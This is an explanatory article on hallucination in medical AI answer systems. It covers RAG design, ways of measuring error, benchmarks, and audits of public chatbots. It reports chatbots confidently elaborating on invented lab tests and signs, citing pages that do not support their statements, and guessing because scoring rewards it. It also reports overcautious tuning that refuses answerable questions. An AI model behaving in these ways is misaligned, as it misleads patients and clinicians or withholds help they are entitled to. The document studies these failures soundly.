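# Generative AI as a curator of medical information: reliability and designs to reduce hallucination

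## Curated, retrieval-based and unconstrained medical answer systems

Curators of medical information choose which studies to include, check each statement against the evidence, replace outdated advice, and word the result for patients or doctors, so that readers can rely on it. Guideline panels, editors of clinical reference works and the staff of national cancer websites have long done this by hand. Generative AI systems, which write new text in reply to a question, now do parts of the same job. When someone asks a chatbot about a drug, the software selects both the facts and the wording, and often nobody checks the answer before the reader sees it. Some of these answers contain hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported.

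Many patients already rely on such answers. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 34% reported using AI chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 20% to understand lab results. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. About 95% of the chatbot health users in the Pew survey found the information at least somewhat helpful, but patients often lack the knowledge to spot a mistake, so this figure measures satisfaction rather than accuracy.

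The most common use of AI among doctors is summarizing medical research and standards of care, which is close to pure curation. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 39% of US physicians reported using AI this way in their practice, up from 13% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% covers awareness as well as use; 72% had at least one AI use in their practice.

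### How a language model produces an answer

These systems are built on a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers adjust the model on a huge body of text until it predicts the next token well. They then train it further, often using human ratings of answers, to follow instructions. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

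No step in this loop looks up a fact. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) point out in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that the same mechanism produces both accurate and invented content, and that both sound equally confident, so readers cannot tell from a sentence's fluency whether it is true.

Mistakes in the training text explain part of the problem. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining pushes a model towards falsehoods even when every training document is true. They compared writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Half the statements in their imagined test come from true text and half are random plausible falsehoods. The model serves as the sorter: it accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where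 |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the model's total probability for the accepted statements and their true total. Both corrections are often small. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, and pretraining itself drives δ down. The intuition is that any falsehood the sorter wrongly accepts holds a fair slice of the model's probability, so the model will sometimes write it. A model that missorts 10% of the test should produce falsehoods in roughly 20% of what it writes, or more.

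How well a model can tell true statements from false ones depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so each one needs to have appeared repeatedly in its training text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues showed that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In medicine, a great many pages mention aspirin for heart attacks, while the right dose of a rarely used drug in kidney failure may appear on very few. Sharpton and colleagues note that hallucination does seem to be more common on obscure topics, though the evidence is still developing.

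Later training removes many of these errors, and Kalai and colleagues attribute many of the rest to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. The team also had four newer models answer each question twice and decline to answer when the two responses were inconsistent. This reduced both errors and correct answers, which makes the fix unattractive to a developer competing on accuracy.

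Sharpton and colleagues call hallucination an inherent consequence of generating plausible text, whereas Kalai and colleagues attribute it to training goals and scoring, and argue that a model could learn to abstain if scoring rewarded it. Their theorem allows for this because it sets a minimum error rate only for models that closely imitate their training text. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would be useless, but it would make no errors.

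Outdated training text causes a different sort of error. A model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it has no training text. In April 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening, recommended a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74. Its 2016 advice had set the routine starting age at 50. A model whose training text ended in 2022 was not trained on the new recommendation, and a later model's training text still includes eight years of web pages with the old starting age. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, a March 2025 preprint by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, lists reliance on obsolete guidelines or data as one of five main groups of medical hallucination. Retraining a large model whenever a guideline changes would be slow and expensive, so many medical systems keep the current guideline text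 outside the model.

### Three kinds of system

Medical answer systems differ in who writes the words that a reader sees, and in who chose the texts behind them.

In a system of fixed, human-approved answers, clinicians write or approve every answer in advance. The software only matches each question to a stored answer, and a language model may do the matching. Such a system cannot invent a dose, though it can pick the wrong stored answer. Its coverage, the share of questions that a system answers rather than declines, is lower because a question that nobody foresaw gets no answer. When a guideline changes, someone has to find and rewrite each affected answer by hand.

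In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) over a vetted source, the system fetches passages from a collection that qualified people wrote or checked, such as a set of guidelines or a national cancer website. The model then writes a new answer from those passages each time. OpenEvidence, a US service for doctors, is close to this type. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes an agreement that lets the service draw on the full text of *JAMA*, *JAMA Network Open* and 11 specialty journals.

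An unconstrained system is a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in its ordinary form, that can answer from its training or the open web. It will try to answer almost any medical question, and no editor has vetted its sources.

The distinction between RAG and unconstrained systems has become less clear. Sharpton and colleagues note that web search is now commonly on by default in the assistants most researchers use, and a chatbot that searches the web before answering is also doing retrieval. The systems still differ in their sources, since anyone can publish on the web, while an editor controls what goes into a vetted source. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that many hospitals are introducing chatbots for physicians built on general-purpose models.

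Search does not eliminate hallucination either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, that their analysis also covers models that search and retrieve. When a search finds nothing useful, a model trained to guess will still tend to guess.

### How RAG answers one question

Suppose a woman of 43 asks whether she should be having mammograms yet, and the system's collection includes the Task Force's 2024 recommendation.

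Before she asks, developers split each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, and one of these contains the starting age. A second program, an embedding model, turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with passages of similar meaning close together. The system stores these vectors.

The embedding model also turns the question into a vector, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

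Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two to show the arithmetic. The question is (0.8, 0.6). A passage on the starting age for mammograms is (0.6, 0.8), one on breast cancer drugs is (1, 0), and one on flu vaccines is (−0.6, 0.8). All of these vectors have length 1, so the passages score 0.96, 0.80 and 0, and the mammogram passage ranks first.

The system then puts the top few passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the woman's question and an instruction to answer only from the passages and cite them. The model still writes its answer token by token, but with the age of 40 now in its prompt, the correct answer is far more probable than it was from training alone. It is not certain, because the model may not follow the instruction or may misread a passage. Retrieval can also make an answer worse if the system fetches the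 wrong passages.

Updating such a system mostly means replacing documents. Once someone removes the 2016 document, adds the 2024 one and computes its vectors, the next answer can draw on the new advice with no retraining. Someone has to remove the old document because its passage on starting age differs from the new one in little more than a number. The two passages' vectors will therefore be nearly the same, and similarity alone cannot show which is current. If both are in the collection, the model may receive either.

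### Grounded answers and true answers

Groundedness is whether the supplied or cited passage supports a statement, while factuality is whether the statement is true according to the best medical evidence, regardless of the source supplied.

An answer to the mammogram question can be grounded in a source and still be false. If the collection contains only the 2016 document, the model may answer, with a genuine citation, that the Task Force recommends routine screening from 50, which is false. Given the same old passage, the model might instead produce the correct age, 40, from its training. That answer would be ungrounded, and a reader who followed the citation would find a different age.

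In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, Basu and Huynh (2026) make a related distinction between hallucinations that contradict the input and those that contradict established medical knowledge. They report that RAG can reduce the second kind by drawing on medical databases and literature. This works only where those texts are correct and current, so the accuracy of a grounded answer depends on how well people maintain the collection.

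The distinction also affects published hallucination rates. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found no consensus on what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content, which would include the grounded answer of 50. A checker that only compared the answer with its passage would not flag it. Hallucination rates are therefore comparable only between studies that used similar definitions.

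### Which designs researchers have tested

RAG has had the most attention. Basu and Huynh searched six databases for studies from January 2019 to April 2025 on reducing hallucinations in healthcare AI. They kept 44 of the 427 records, and 18 of the 44 covered RAG. A study could count under several strategies. The table lists the six strategies for which they reported both a reduction in hallucinations and a count of studies.

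| Strategy | Studies | Reported reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 18 | 30–50% |
| Knowledge graphs (structured maps of medical facts and their links) | 12 | 25–45% |
| Self-reflection (the model checks and revises its own answer) | 10 | 20–35% |
| Specialised training | 10 | 15–25% |
| Human review | 7 | 85–95% |
| Red teaming (experts deliberately try to provoke errors) | 7 | 20–40% |

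These reductions are relative, so a 30–50% cut would leave a system that gave 20 false answers in 100 still giving 10 to 14. They are also rough estimates. Basu and Huynh did not pool the studies' results because the studies measured such different things, and they rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality. The figures for human review and red teaming are the least reliable. Basu and Huynh describe the 85–95% for human review as a reduction in hallucinations in one place and as overall accuracy in another, and they elsewhere describe the 20–40% for red teaming as an improvement in detecting hallucinations. The review has no separate category for fixed, human-approved answers. The closest is human review, which includes clinicians approving AI-written text before patients see it.

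More recent literature adds little evidence for its volume. Heydari and Alavi searched up to July 2026 and included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical tests. One tested a RAG system for urology, which gave better responses than a baseline model in 88.5% of cases on a set of 150 questions. A small model with retrieval beat a much larger one without it, and the system declined to answer when asked about "Aadhises", a made-up disease. Another of the five, a later version of the study by Kim and colleagues, attributed more than 64% of hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. If this holds more widely, many errors will remain even if systems retrieve better passages.

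Most published tests used models older than those in use in December 2026. The search by Basu and Huynh ended in April 2025, and the preprint by Kim and colleagues tested models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Even a comparison of medical and general systems published in June 2026 used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Spichak, and all three developers have since released newer models. The older tests probably overstate how often current models get common questions wrong. It is harder to know whether RAG's advantage has lasted, because a stronger model leaves fewer errors for retrieval to remove but may also make better use of the passages it receives.

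## How the reliability of medical answers is measured

Hallucination rates depend on which total researchers divide the errors by, so two teams can test the same system, agree on every error it makes, and still report rates of 2.5% and 40%.

Suppose a system receives 100 medical questions, and its source contains the answers to 92 of them. The system answers 80 of those 92 and gets 8 wrong. It declines the other 20 questions, including 12 whose answers are in the source. The 80 answers contain 400 claims, or single checkable statements, and 10 of the claims are wrong.

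| Errors divided by | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 ÷ 400 | 2.5% |
| All questions | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Answers given | 8 ÷ 80 | 10% |
| Incorrect responses | 8 ÷ 20 | 40% |

The 20 incorrect responses are the 8 wrong answers plus the 12 questions that the system declined but should have answered. The system also declined 20 questions in total, but the matching numbers are a coincidence.

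*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 programs that store facts from a patient's earlier conversations for a chatbot to use. It measured the hallucination rate as the share of incorrect responses that were confident wrong answers, and reported rates from 60% to 92%. These rates mean little without the accuracy scores. A program called Letta had a hallucination rate of 80%, against 60% for one called ReMem, but Letta got about half the questions right and ReMem only a third. If the hallucination rates and accuracy scores come from the same runs, both programs gave a confident wrong answer to about 40% of all questions.

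A system can score worse on this measure after it improves. If the system in the example correctly answered the 12 questions it should not have declined, its 8 wrong answers would be the only incorrect responses left, and its rate would rise from 40% to 100%.

Three other figures, taken together, give a clearer picture:

coverage = answers given ÷ questions asked = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

error among answers = wrong answers ÷ answers given = 8 ÷ 80 = 10%

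false refusal rate = answerable questions declined ÷ all answerable questions = 12 ÷ 92 ≈ 13%

A question is answerable if the system's source contains the answer. Here, 92 questions are answerable, and the system was right to decline the other 8. To determine whether the system was right to decline a question, someone has to search the source for the answer.

A study that reports only the error among answers can make an overcautious system look good. Suppose developers adjusted this system so that it declined another 20 questions, including 4 of the 8 it had got wrong. Its error among answers would fall from 10% to just under 7%, but its coverage would drop to 60%, and it would refuse 35% of the questions it could have answered.

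### Splitting a long answer into claims

A chatbot's answer can give a correct dose in one sentence and an invented side effect in the next. Marking the whole answer right or wrong would hide this difference, so researchers often split the answer into claims and check each one. The approach goes back to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. They had language models write biographies, broke each biography into single-fact statements, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. In medicine, researchers check the statements against a guideline or a set of journal articles instead.

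The share of wrong claims can be misleading, though. Suppose a chatbot tells the 43-year-old woman from the earlier example that the Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years for women aged 50 to 74. This answer contains three claims, about the interval, the starting age and the stopping age. Only the starting age is wrong, so the error rate is 33%, but she would conclude she can wait seven years. If the chatbot added seven true statements about how mammograms work, the error rate would fall to 10% and the advice would be just as bad.

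Claim counts also exclude anything the chatbot failed to mention, because reviewers extract claims only from the text it wrote. When software extracts and checks the claims, it adds errors of its own.

### Exam questions and physicians' rubrics

Developers have long reported scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Its usual English test has 1,273 questions. Google's Med-PaLM models eventually reached 86.5%, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026). In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models and found an average of 78.4%, even though some were very small. They describe the group of tests that includes MedQA as mostly saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them.

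Multiple-choice scores also depend partly on the format. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the options in a small medical test called M-ARC, Grok 4's scores differed by 11 points between runs, compared with 2 points when the order was fixed. Patients' questions don't come with a list of options that includes the right answer, and a model that picks the right letter might still write something false when answering in its own words.

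HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to real use. It contains 5,000 conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). A criterion might be that the answer tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. Another language model, called a model judge, then decides whether the response meets each criterion. Because the physicians list what a good answer should contain, this method catches omissions that claim-splitting misses.

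HealthBench no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that reviews medical AI tests, ran eight models on it, from flagships to lighter versions, and found that their scores had a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The project dropped HealthBench and kept a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which contains 525 cases built around clinicians' questions. Among the ten models that ranked highest across the project's five tests, the median score was 69.1 out of 100 for patient communication, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculation. On safety and ethics, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0.

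The five tests together contain just 32 communication tasks and 34 calculation tasks, so a few cases could shift those medians. None of the tests focuses on helping patients, which leaves a gap for anyone judging a chatbot meant for the public.

### Criteria linked to evidence

A high HealthBench score shows that a model's answers meet criteria written by physicians. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing test, objects that HealthBench doesn't formally link its criteria to medical evidence. This makes it unclear whether a "correct" answer follows a guideline or only one doctor's opinion.

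*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med Evidence Bench, a test of 1,536 items, all in Chinese, at three levels. Physicians broke each expected answer into small criteria, 6,411 in all, and linked every criterion that states a medical claim to a specific passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook. A model earns points for the criteria it meets, but scores nothing on an item if it makes a safety-critical error such as altering a lab value.

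| Type of item | Number of items | Scores of ten models (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about guidelines | 319 | 0.975–0.997 |
| Short cases that state the clinical question | 852 | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real lab reports with no clinical problem stated | 365 | 0.182–0.447 |

The models could recall the guidelines but earned far fewer points when applying them to a patient. On the lab reports, they earned on average 77% of the points for spotting relevant findings, but about 16% of the points for matching those findings to evidence or for recommending what to do next.

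Part of this drop comes from the scoring. A response earned the points for matching evidence only if it named a source, most often a Chinese guideline, but the models were not prompted to name one. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose those points. Zhao and colleagues did not test physicians on the same items, so it is hard to know how poor a score of 0.447 is.

Longer answers also tend to score higher, since they have more chances to meet a criterion. When Zhao and colleagues told two models to write shorter or longer answers, scores rose by about 0.06 for every extra 1,000 characters, which is larger than many of the gaps between models. But adjusting for length did not change the ranking on lab reports.

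### Tests of spotting false answers

Other tests measure whether a model can recognise a false answer. For *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 questions and answers drawn from medical research papers and had a language model write a false version of each answer. Three models then tried to pick the true version. The team generally kept a false answer only if at least one model chose it over the true one, and labelled it hard if all three did.

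They scored detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really are false) with recall (the share of false answers that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model's F1 score on the hard answers was 0.625, which is lower than a program would get by flagging every answer as false. On a test with equal numbers of true and false answers, that program would have an F1 of 0.667 (precision 0.5, recall 1). However, the models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and the "hard" label is based on what three small models of that period got wrong.

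MedHallu also covers some kinds of error much better than others. Of its false answers, 76% are irrelevant replies based on a misreading of the question. Only 0.5% contain invented studies or statistics, so the test gives little information about how well a model detects those.

Med-HALT, from 2023, includes a task that replaces the correct option in exam questions with "none of the above", so the model has to reject every plausible answer. Warner and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on all but two tests in the *Medmarks* collection, and this task was one of the two. Extra reasoning may help models less when all the specific answers listed are wrong.

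Neither test measures how often a chatbot hallucinates when a patient asks it a question. A model could be good at spotting other models' false answers and still produce its own.

### How far clinicians agree

Most of these tests rely on clinicians' judgement, and clinicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether a response met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

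Agreement of 77.5% sounds fairly high, but two people who graded at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The HealthBench physicians judged that a response met the criterion 77% of the time. Two graders who each said yes at random 77% of the time would both say yes in 59% of cases and both say no in 5%, so they would agree in about 65%. The observed agreement was 0.775, so kappa is about (0.775 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.36. This is approximate because some cases had more than two graders. The estimate is below 0.41, where moderate agreement starts by a common convention.

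Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For HealthBench, alpha is 1 − (0.225 ÷ 0.35), also about 0.36. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of graders, even when some grades are missing. On a scale with several steps, it can also count grades that are close together as a smaller disagreement than grades that are far apart.

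Both statistics are especially useful when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers check 1,000 claims and each flags 50 as false, with only 10 in common. They agree on 92% of the claims, yet kappa is only 0.16, because they disagree about most of the suspected errors.

Disagreement on this scale makes small differences between systems hard to interpret. If system A meets 80% of 500 criteria and system B meets 78%, the gap is 10 criteria. Physicians who disagree as often as those in HealthBench would split on about 112 criteria for each system, so a different panel could reverse the ranking. A larger test would average out random disagreement but would not correct a preference shared by the whole panel, such as for cautious answers. Model judges have the same problem because researchers usually check them against physicians' grades.

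Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, so replacing unusually strict or lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement. Together, the physician and the criterion left 82% of the variation unexplained. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. Uncertainty in the medicine itself made no difference. Clearer test cases could therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

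In Med Evidence Bench, physicians agreed more on whether a response had matched the findings to evidence (individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.81) than on whether it had applied that evidence correctly (0.48 to 0.69). The second judgment is closer to what a patient needs to know, but small differences in its scores are less meaningful because physicians agree on it less.

### Harm, omissions and repeated questions

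An accuracy score counts a slightly wrong follow-up date and a fatal dose as one error each. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much harm a system's advice could cause. They adapted 100 real cases in which doctors had asked specialists for help. Panels of three physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). An error counts as severe if the system recommends an action rated 1 or leaves out one rated 9, provided all three raters agreed on the severity.

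A 2026 revision of the study tested 20 language models and four RAG tools for clinicians. Their advice had the potential to cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the RAG tools had the lowest rates. The team calculated that doing nothing would have that potential in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for even the worst system.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A claim checker would have missed these, because an answer can leave out an urgent test even when every sentence in it is true. The figure is probably somewhat inflated, since the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the response only implied it. The results also describe potential harm if a doctor followed the advice exactly, not harm to actual patients.

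Wu and colleagues also calculated an overall score in which mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights to keep the ranking of systems stable, not to indicate that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

If omissions can cause severe harm, declining to answer can too. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour safer), GPT-5.2 scored 4, while the other five models scored 1 or 2.

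Answer keys also go out of date. A chatbot that gives the current starting age for mammograms would be scored as wrong against a key written before the Task Force's 2024 change. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer model judges could correct poor reference answers. This is helpful, but a judge that does so is no longer applying the key. Med Evidence Bench records the version of each guideline, so its maintainers can find the criteria that need checking when a guideline changes. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried this across successive versions.

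Finally, a single run cannot show whether a system answers consistently. If a system has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it will get that question right five times in a row only 59% of the time. Another system with the same 90% average might always get the same 90 out of 100 questions right. Zhao and colleagues submitted each item once. The *InclusionMed* team ran each HealthBench Professional case eight times but averaged the grades, which hides this kind of inconsistency.

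Patients and doctors also describe the same problem in different ways. Wu and colleagues made ten altered versions of each case, for example by adding an old illness to the patient's history. Specialists confirmed that the changes should not affect the advice. Every model performed worse on the altered cases, but the RAG tools declined less than the general-purpose models.

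## General-purpose chatbots: wrong answers, invented details and weak citations

General-purpose chatbots answer nearly every medical question they receive, including questions based on a false premise. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five public chatbots. Only two of the 250 replies were refusals, and the team rated about half of the replies problematic.

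### Answers to leading questions

BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) describes this audit, published in *BMJ Open*. Tiller's team wrote ten questions in each of five fields: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to the news site PsyPost, the team tested Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (the model behind Meta AI), Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022.

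Two experts in each field rated the replies, calling a reply problematic if a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from a US infectious disease research centre, lists 75 of the 250 replies (30%) as somewhat problematic and 49 (19.6%) as highly problematic. The raters also assessed completeness and false balance, which means presenting scientific and unscientific claims as if the evidence for them were similar. A reply can be incomplete or falsely balanced without containing a false sentence, so these percentages are not quite hallucination rates.

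Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic replies. These questions usually asked for a list, such as which diets might work best against cancer. The rest came from closed questions, which had a set answer that matched the scientific consensus. A closed question might ask whether a certain diet cures cancer.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. On the audit's z-scores, where a lower number means fewer problems than expected, vaccines scored −2.57 and cancer −2.12, compared with +1.25 for stem cells, +3.74 for athletic performance and +4.35 for nutrition. One likely reason is that public health agencies and cancer charities have published a lot of consistent advice online about vaccines and cancer, while much of the writing on diet and sport comes from people selling something.

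Differences between the chatbots were smaller. Overall quality did not differ significantly, though Grok gave more highly problematic replies than expected by chance and Gemini gave the fewest. BMJ's figure for Grok, 29 out of 50, probably counts all of its problematic replies. If it counted only the highly problematic ones, the other four chatbots would have produced only 20 between them, which is unlikely.

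The figure of one half does not apply to ordinary questions, because Tiller's team deliberately worded the prompts to push the models towards misinformation or bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on tracing the sources of AI health information, makes the same objection. Without neutrally worded versions of the 50 questions, nobody can tell how much of the failure came from the wording. The results apply better to people who already half believe a false claim, because they tend to ask leading questions without meaning to.

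*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports a small test of newer models on a less contentious subject, tears in the cartilage and ligaments on the little-finger side of the wrist. ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity each gave 11 replies. Eight of the 44 replies (18%) contained at least one inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini, and none met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice.

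ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors, but 11 replies are too few to show that a chatbot is reliable. A chatbot that gets 20% of its replies wrong would have about a 9% chance of giving 11 correct replies in a row.

The wording was also too hard for many patients. The wrist study's target was text that a US sixth-grader, aged 11 or 12, could follow. By one common readability formula, ChatGPT 5.5 wrote at about an eighth-grade level, and Copilot and Gemini at about an eleventh-grade level. The older chatbots in Tiller's audit wrote at a level suited to college graduates.

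### Invented details in the question

Users sometimes include an error in a question without noticing it, as when a patient mishears the name of a test or a doctor copies an old mistake from one note into the next. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) measured how often models accept such errors in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 patient cases, each with one invented lab test, physical sign or disease, and had physicians check them. The inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", according to the health news service HealthDay.

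Six models answered every case under three conditions, producing 5,400 replies. The conditions were default settings, a caution added to the prompt, and a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token.

According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a reply counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real. It passed if it expressed doubt, flagged a possible error or left the detail out. On default settings, hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82.7% across the six models, and a version of DeepSeek had the highest.

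Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, which fits the way models produce text. If a model's most probable response to a question about serum neurostatin is to explain what a high level means, removing randomness makes that explanation more likely.

The caution helped much more. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes it as a one-line reminder to the model that the information it had received might be inaccurate. Later in 2025, the same group repeated the exercise on GPT-5 (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*).

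| Model | Accepted the invented detail by default | With the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 was more easily misled than its predecessor by default, but far less easily misled with the caution. Evidently, it could question the invented terms in most cases but usually didn't unless instructed to. This is encouraging for developers of medical products, who can add such a caution for every user. It is less helpful to people using ordinary chatbots, who would have to suspect a mistake to think of adding one.

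These rates apply only to questions that contain an invented detail, and most questions don't. The test also doesn't measure how often models reject real terms. Every case included a fabrication, so a model that flagged every term as doubtful would have scored perfectly. If a doctor asked about an Osborn wave, a real but uncommon sign on the heart tracings of people with severe hypothermia, the same model might wrongly label it an invention. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to add cases with rare but real terms and count the false alarms.

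The group has since tested models on false claims in more natural settings. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports a February 2026 study that ran more than a million prompts through nine models. The models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes or social media discussions of health. Summarising patients' notes is a common use of AI in hospitals, so a false entry could pass into the summary.

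Retrieval might help here, because a search for a disease that does not exist should find nothing. The urology system did decline to answer about "Aadhises", but that was a single made-up term. The Mount Sinai group planned to test retrieval tools next.

### Citations that do not support the answer

A reader who doubts a chatbot's answer can check the pages it cites. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three things the reader must establish: that the source exists, that it supports the particular claim, and that it is adequate for the person and decision in question. Chatbots have had trouble providing citations that meet each of these conditions.

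In Tiller's audit, the median completeness of the references was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. Even an accurate reference can lead to a page that doesn't support the chatbot's claim. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, an automated test for this problem built at Stanford University.

The process starts with real web pages so that the questions are new and no model can have memorised the answers. The team collected 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website for patients, from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. A doctor checked 100 of the 1,200 questions and found that all 100 matched their page and could be answered.

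Each tested model then wrote a short answer with a list of sources, and GPT-4 split every answer into single statements. A doctor compared 330 of these statements with the original answers and found that all 330 appeared there and that GPT-4 had missed only six others.

In the last step, the software downloaded each cited page, and GPT-4 checked every statement in an answer against every page the answer cited. A statement passed if at least one page supported it, and an answer was fully supported only if all its statements passed.

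The team ran the test in January 2024 on GPT-4 with web search and on four models without it: GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro. Only 40% to 70% of the web addresses from the models without search worked. For each model, the Internet Archive had copies of at most 6.5% of the dead links, so the models had probably invented most of them. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), a summary by members of the team, adds that as few as 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported.

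Web search eliminated the invented web addresses, but about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with search were unsupported by any page it cited. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

The main problem was that cited pages did not always support the model's statements, rather than that the websites were poor. GPT-4 with search cited the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health most often. In one answer, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The page it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy. In another answer, it stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, although the cited source concluded the opposite.

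Unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers. The answers the doctor checked averaged between four and five statements. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about a fifth of answers that long would be fully supported, but slightly more than half were. The type of question explains some of this clustering. GPT-4 with search fully supported only 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit, and did better on those from the Mayo Clinic and UpToDate. The Reddit questions are the closest to what patients type, and many have no clear answer on any one page.

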